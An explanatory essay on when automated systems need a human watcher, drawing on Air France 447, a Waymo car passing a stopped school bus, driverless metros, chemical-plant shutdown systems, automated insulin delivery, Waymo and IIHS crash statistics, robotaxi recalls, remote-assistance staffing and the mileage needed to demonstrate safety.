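Many people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are real, as most participants did in experiments by Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s. This compromise also makes little sense. Someone using it with the detector above would answer 9% of alarms and, if they chose at random, respond to only about 9 of the 99 real dangers.

Quickly checking an independent source works much better. If this check is as accurate as the detector and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, it clears 989 of the 999 false alarms and wrongly dismisses only one real alarm. About 91% of the remaining alarms are then real. The operator needs such a source and enough time to consult it.

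False alarms and misses affect people differently. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly to an alarm or stop responding. After misses, they no longer trust silence and spend more time checking the raw data, which takes attention from their other work. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two in a 2007 study of 32 students who tracked a moving target and watched gauges with an imperfect alarm. An alarm prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made the students less willing to act on alarms and to rely on silence, while misses appeared to reduce only their reliance on silence.

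That result doesn't show that designers should always prefer misses, because the experiment measured performance at a computer task, where missing a gauge is much less serious than failing to detect a pedestrian.

### Air France flight 447

An Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board crashed into the Atlantic. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the last minutes of the flight from its recorders. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in charge when ice apparently blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected.

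The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power, listed in a table in their procedures, until the speeds returned. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet (11,600 metres), lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

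The fault was hard to recognise from the cockpit. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message clearly reported this. The screen instead listed other failures that the fault had caused. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The computers had also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and at times the guidance bars on the displays signalled the pilots to raise the nose.

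Then the stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots (111 km/h), and the deeply stalled aircraft was moving so slowly through the air that the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he pulled the nose back up in response, which silenced the warning.

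The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

The co-pilots did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had never practised it, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The BEA examined 17 similar events and found that those crews also rarely used the procedure and often thought the stall warning did not fit the situation. They had some reason to distrust it, because brief stall warnings can occur in ordinary turbulence once the protections are off. Those crews lived, which suggests that a crew could survive ignoring a brief warning as long as nobody pulled the nose up and kept it there.

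In this accident the automation detected that its sensor data was bad and handed control to the pilots at once. That is supposed to be the favourable case for a system that relies on a person on standby. The two pilots were awake, qualified and at the controls, but less than a minute after the handover they had flown the aircraft outside its safe flight limits.

### The school bus in Austin

A person can also overrule a machine that has done the right thing. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law requires other drivers to stop then. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

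The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

It was daylight and the weather was clear, so fog or darkness probably did not impair the sensors. The car had stopped correctly and sent a query about the right thing, but a person's wrong answer made both useless. Remote assistance also depends on staffing and response time, but neither appears to have been the main problem here.

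The NTSB released these preliminary findings on 3 March 2026, before it had determined a probable cause, and it has not explained why the assistant answered as they did. A single case also can't show how often remote assistants are wrong, or how many of the software's mistakes they correct. The software was also a weak point. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

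### What helps, and what has not

Earlier warnings give drivers more time to take over, but a warning can come too early. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on speed and traffic. From these figures they calculate that a good warning gives drivers about 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 they need on average to take over. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may see nothing wrong and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and adjust the warning, an approach that still needs testing. Adjusting the warning doesn't help if the system detects the problem too late, as Tesla's did in some of the crashes NHTSA is investigating.

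Displaying a machine's uncertainty can prepare people to take over before they are asked to. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow and showed some of them a continuous estimate of how well the car could cope. When the car needed help, those drivers took over faster on average. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they trusted the display to warn them. This works if the estimate is right, but a car that failed to detect that its sensors were impaired would show high confidence to a driver who had learned to look elsewhere.

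To improve on a machine's decisions, a person who knows when to doubt it also needs information that the machine lacks. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a computer model. Showing people the model's confidence led them to rely on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final predictions did not become more accurate, and the researchers suggest that this was because people had too little information beyond what the model already had.

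Training helps most when it includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults, and exposed half the students to wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong one. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. Bainbridge had already pointed out that such exercises cannot cover faults nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems, and thought the operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training.

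Adding a second person may not improve supervision. In experiments on automation bias, two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing events that the automation had missed. In one study, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced such errors.

Cameras that track a driver's gaze can catch obvious neglect, like the Uber operator in Tempe looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, but they can't ensure that the driver understands what is ahead. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018 with cars whose automation worked almost perfectly. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the road, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them what the system could not do.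 Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

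## Which systems run without a person watching, and what makes that possible?

Many machines run without anyone watching them, although their sensors are no more exact than a car's. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that imperfect sensing always requires a human watcher. Four conditions make unwatched operation possible:

1. The designers restrict the operating conditions, so the sensors meet fewer surprises.
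2. The system can reach a safe state by itself.
3. The task tolerates errors as large as those the sensors usually make.
4. Someone has measured how often the system fails, and the rate is acceptably low.

Few systems meet all four completely.

| System | Operating conditions | Safe state | Tolerable sensor error | Evidence about failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Closed track | Stopped train | Several metres | Decades of service and calculated rates |
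| Industrial shutdown system | One plant, a few quantities | Closed valves, idle plant | The margin below the danger limit | Regular tests |
| Automated insulin delivery | One wearer, who announces meals | Preset insulin rate, for a limited time | Roughly 20% | Clinical trials and injury reports |
| Driverless taxi | Mapped cities | Stop at the roadside or in the lane | Varies with the traffic | Crash statistics, mainly from Waymo |

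### Driverless metros

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless urban line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018, according to the public transport association UITP, fully automated metro lines had a total length of more than 1,000 kilometres. Tunnels, fences and often platform doors keep people and cars off the track, so the train rarely has to recognise an object. The control system mainly needs to know where each train is and how fast it is moving. On many modern lines it works like this:

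1. The train estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels.
2. It corrects the estimate whenever it passes a transponder at a known place on the track.
3. It sends its position by radio to a computer beside the line.
4. The computer adds a margin for the position error and tells the next train how far it may go.
5. If the messages stop, the train brakes.

If the wheel count can be wrong by up to 1% and the transponders are 500 metres apart, a train's calculated position is never wrong by more than 5 metres. The computer can treat every train as 5 metres longer at each end, which keeps trains slightly further apart, so the error does no harm. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1.3 metres per second squared stops in 190 metres, and it can do so almost anywhere on the line, whereas an aircraft with frozen sensors can't stop in flight.

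Older lines detect trains with an electric current in the rails. The current holds a relay closed until a train's axles divert it. A broken wire or a dead battery also opens the relay, so most faults register as a train and stop traffic. Engineers call this design fail-safe, but it doesn't protect against faults that keep the relay closed when a train is present. In Washington in June 2009, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and the automatic control let the next train run into it. The moving train had an operator in the cab, but she applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died.

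A driverless train in Yokohama ran backwards into the buffers at the end of its line in June 2019 and injured more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction command to the motors had broken. The motor controller kept the old direction when the signal disappeared, while the rest of the system operated as if the train had changed direction. The designers had not programmed the train to stop if this signal was lost. A person in the front cab might have noticed the wrong direction at once, but a simple comparison between the commanded direction and the movement of the wheels would also have detected it.

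People in the control rooms of driverless metros talk to passengers, reroute trains and send staff to breakdowns, but they do not watch each train for sensor errors. It is sometimes better for a train to keep moving than to stop. If one catches fire in a tunnel, for example, it is usually better to bring it to the next station, where passengers can get out.

### Industrial shutdown systems

A chemical plant often has an automatic shutdown system that is separate from its ordinary controls. Suppose a vessel normally works at 8 bar and could burst at 15. If the pressure reaches 10 bar, the system cuts the air supply to a valve, and a spring closes it. The valve also closes if the air supply fails. A sensor error of 0.1 bar hardly matters because the shutdown is set 5 bar below the pressure at which the vessel could burst.

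These systems have a further advantage over most automation, because staff can measure how often they fail without waiting for an accident. They imitate a high pressure and check that the valve closes. If hidden faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test the system at intervals of $T$, a fault lasts half an interval on average before someone finds it. The probability that the system fails when the plant needs it is therefore about

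$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a pressure vessel's protection system develops one hidden fault in 50 years and is tested yearly, it is out of action 1% of the time on average. If dangerous pressure occurs once in 10 years, it will coincide with a failed protection system about once in 1,000 years. Testing twice a year would double that interval.

The calculation depends on people doing the tests properly and leaving the equipment in working order. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank's level gauge that had stuck 14 times in the preceding months stuck again during filling on 11 December 2005. The control-room staff and their alarms both relied on that gauge, so the staff had no warning. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. Petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people.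 Continuous watching added little, but a maintenance worker who knew what the padlock was for could have prevented the explosion.

Nuclear designers avoid depending on quick human action. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects protection systems to work without operators for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. Operators still matter after that, and they can make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island.

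### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An automated system combines an insulin pump with a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes. It keeps adjusting the dose while the wearer sleeps.

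Glucose sensors are much less exact than a pressure gauge. Makers of leading models report an average error of about 8 to 9%. The US Food and Drug Administration requires sensors for such systems to be within 20% of a laboratory value in at least 87% of readings. A sensor that takes 288 readings a day could be off by more than 20% in 37 of them and still meet this requirement. The sensor also measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood. If blood glucose falls by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute, a lag of 10 minutes makes the reading 20 mg/dL too high.

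Control-IQ, a widely used system from Tandem, limits the effect of such errors. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), it stops the background supply of insulin. If the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, it can give an extra dose of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. The dose is only 60% of the amount that would bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL. If readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a rate that the wearer and doctor chose in advance.

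If a wearer's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, a system that predicts 200 mg/dL when the right figure is 180 gives 1.08 units instead of 0.84, which lowers glucose by an unnecessary 12 mg/dL. The system can correct that by supplying less insulin later. But if it predicts 300 when the right figure is 100, it gives 2.28 units, enough to lower glucose by 114 mg/dL, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The limits make ordinary errors harmless but do not protect the wearer from a large one.

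The preset rate is only partly safe because it does not respond to exercise, illness or a forgotten meal. Stopping all insulin protects against low glucose for a while but causes ketoacidosis if it continues for many hours. The wearer therefore stays ready to respond to alarms for low glucose, lost readings or a blocked pump. The wearer eats sugar when glucose is low, replaces the sensor and tubing, and usually tells the system about meals. A finger-prick test provides an independent reading when symptoms do not match the display.

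In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used an insulin pump and sensor without automatic control. The automated group's share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, although one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after a pump problem. Even with inexact sensors, automation kept glucose in range for more of the time than people did when they made the decisions themselves from the same kind of readings.

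A sensor fault can still do serious harm. In November 2025, Abbott issued a correction for about 3 million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States because some gave falsely low readings over long periods. The FDA's notice listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. These totals cover all users, many of whom dose insulin by hand. A falsely low reading would lead an automated pump to deliver too little insulin and might lead a person to skip a dose. Abbott told users to replace affected sensors and to check with a blood glucose meter if a reading did not match their symptoms.

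### Waymo's crash record

City streets are far more varied than a metro tunnel, so driverless taxis are a harder test of unwatched automation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
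|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row reflects about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, chance variation in a count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 95% fewer airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 41% fewer rear-end airbag crashes. The journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the same general method to the first 56.7 million miles.

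Waymo selects and publishes these comparisons itself, although the crash reports come from a compulsory federal scheme and other researchers can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, provides an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies must report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report them, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all automated test cars and taxis in the data, only 22% of 736 crashes met or might have met this standard.

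By this measure, driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, though with very few miles. Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but that figure is based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's later and larger count, its cars had 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries.

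The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dangerous parts of the city where its cars often drive, and it adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. The injury crash rate of Waymo's cars is well below the human rate in both comparisons, by 90% and 76% respectively, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

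Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

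Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that the cars have driven only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The criticism is accurate, and this restriction limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison unfair, since the human benchmark comes from the same areas. None of these cities has much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. Human crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that a rate below the human average does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", and that their result may not hold for other companies or new locations.

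### Smoke, floods and closed lanes

A driverless taxi's safe state is to stop, but stopping can take judgement. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over for safety, dragging her about 6 metres and probably making her injuries worse.

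Smoke caused a less serious failure on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox taxi drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not closed off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the taxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put out cones. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July. The company found no similar events. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the top US road-safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency workers.

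In a similar recall for flooding, the car detected the danger but responded wrongly, so better sensors would not have fixed the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, registered water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's first remedy, on the same day, was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of floods on faster roads. This restriction made up for the weakness in the software until Waymo could develop a permanent repair.

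Waymo has had more trouble on motorways. It issued one recall after cars drove past signs closing a ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026 it issued two more, covering all 4,488 vehicles, for entering closed motorway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days before the November recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

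These events hardly affect Waymo's crash statistics, which count only crashes on surface streets. A car in a closed lane may endanger road workers many times without hitting one. The recalls also show that systems running without a person watching still need people to review them.

### The people who remain

Driverless taxis have no one on board watching the road, but people help them remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, too few to watch them all. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports a fleet of 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027.

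The staffing figure does not show how often the cars request help. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet drove about 4 million miles in that time. If every request took 30 seconds and the assistants were never idle, they could answer about one for every 3 miles of driving. The actual number of requests may be far smaller, but Waymo has not published it.

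In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their vehicles get remote help, and all seven refused to say. In the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his staff argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risk. They also object that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence.

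In a letter that Markey published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) and other companies' replies, Waymo calls the raw number of requests for assistance "not material" to the system's performance. Waymo says its cars often request confirmation when they could continue without it, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. It adds that a car can reject the advice it receives, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

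Level 4 allows remote assistance, so requests for help alone do not disprove a car's autonomy. But Waymo could address its own objection to the raw count of requests by publishing how many of the assistants' answers changed what a car did. The crash record covers cars that had remote assistance, so it cannot show how safe they would be without it. The Austin school-bus case also casts doubt on the assurance that a car will reject dangerous advice.

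The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds one way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office lists averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. A person also needs time to look and decide, and Waymo says in its letter that advice takes "a matter of seconds" to arrive. Even with no signal delay, advice would arrive too late in an emergency, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself.

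Delay matters less if the vehicle can wait safely. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, says a lorry that got no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waiting for human help works badly when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. A company that assumes requests will arrive independently when it plans staffing can have too few people when one event affects the whole fleet.

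### How many miles are enough?

To remove the watcher, a company needs evidence that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

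Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate below 1 per 100 million, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The absence of fatal crashes over a shorter distance is weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in their data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and cars with that same rate would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Serious injuries are more frequent, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles, but the comparison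 is evidence about deaths only if whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths.

The same rule applies to the other systems. The 112 people in the Control-IQ trial each used the system for six months, 56 years in total, without an episode of severe low glucose. That rules out only a rate higher than about one episode per 19 years of use. Railway engineers often require fewer than one dangerous signalling failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this by observation would take 1,000 trains running 18 hours a day for about 46 years without a failure. The engineers instead calculate the rate from tests of the parts and an analysis of the design, which works only if they have thought of every important fault. The broken wire in Yokohama was a fault the designers had not handled.

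Driverless cars pose a further problem because their software changes while the company collects evidence of their safety. The 3/n rule assumes that every mile has the same risk, but Waymo's 271 million miles include many software versions. Miles driven on city streets in Phoenix also provide little evidence about how the cars would handle closed motorway lanes or snow. A company that counted only miles with its latest software might never reach 300 million before the next update, but to include earlier miles it has to argue that the update did not introduce a new fault.

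When a company tests a car with a human supervisor on board, a good supervisor prevents the crashes that the company wants to count. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, or test the software on past crashes. Waymo tested its software on simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating known crashes cannot reveal dangers that human drivers never cause, such as a car dragging a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

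A company can limit the harm from dangers it does not yet know about by starting with a small fleet. At the mileage Waymo reported in February 2026, 100 cars would drive about 7 million miles a year. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about 0.8 deaths a year. At the same rate, the 20,000 cars Waymo plans would cause about 170 deaths a year.
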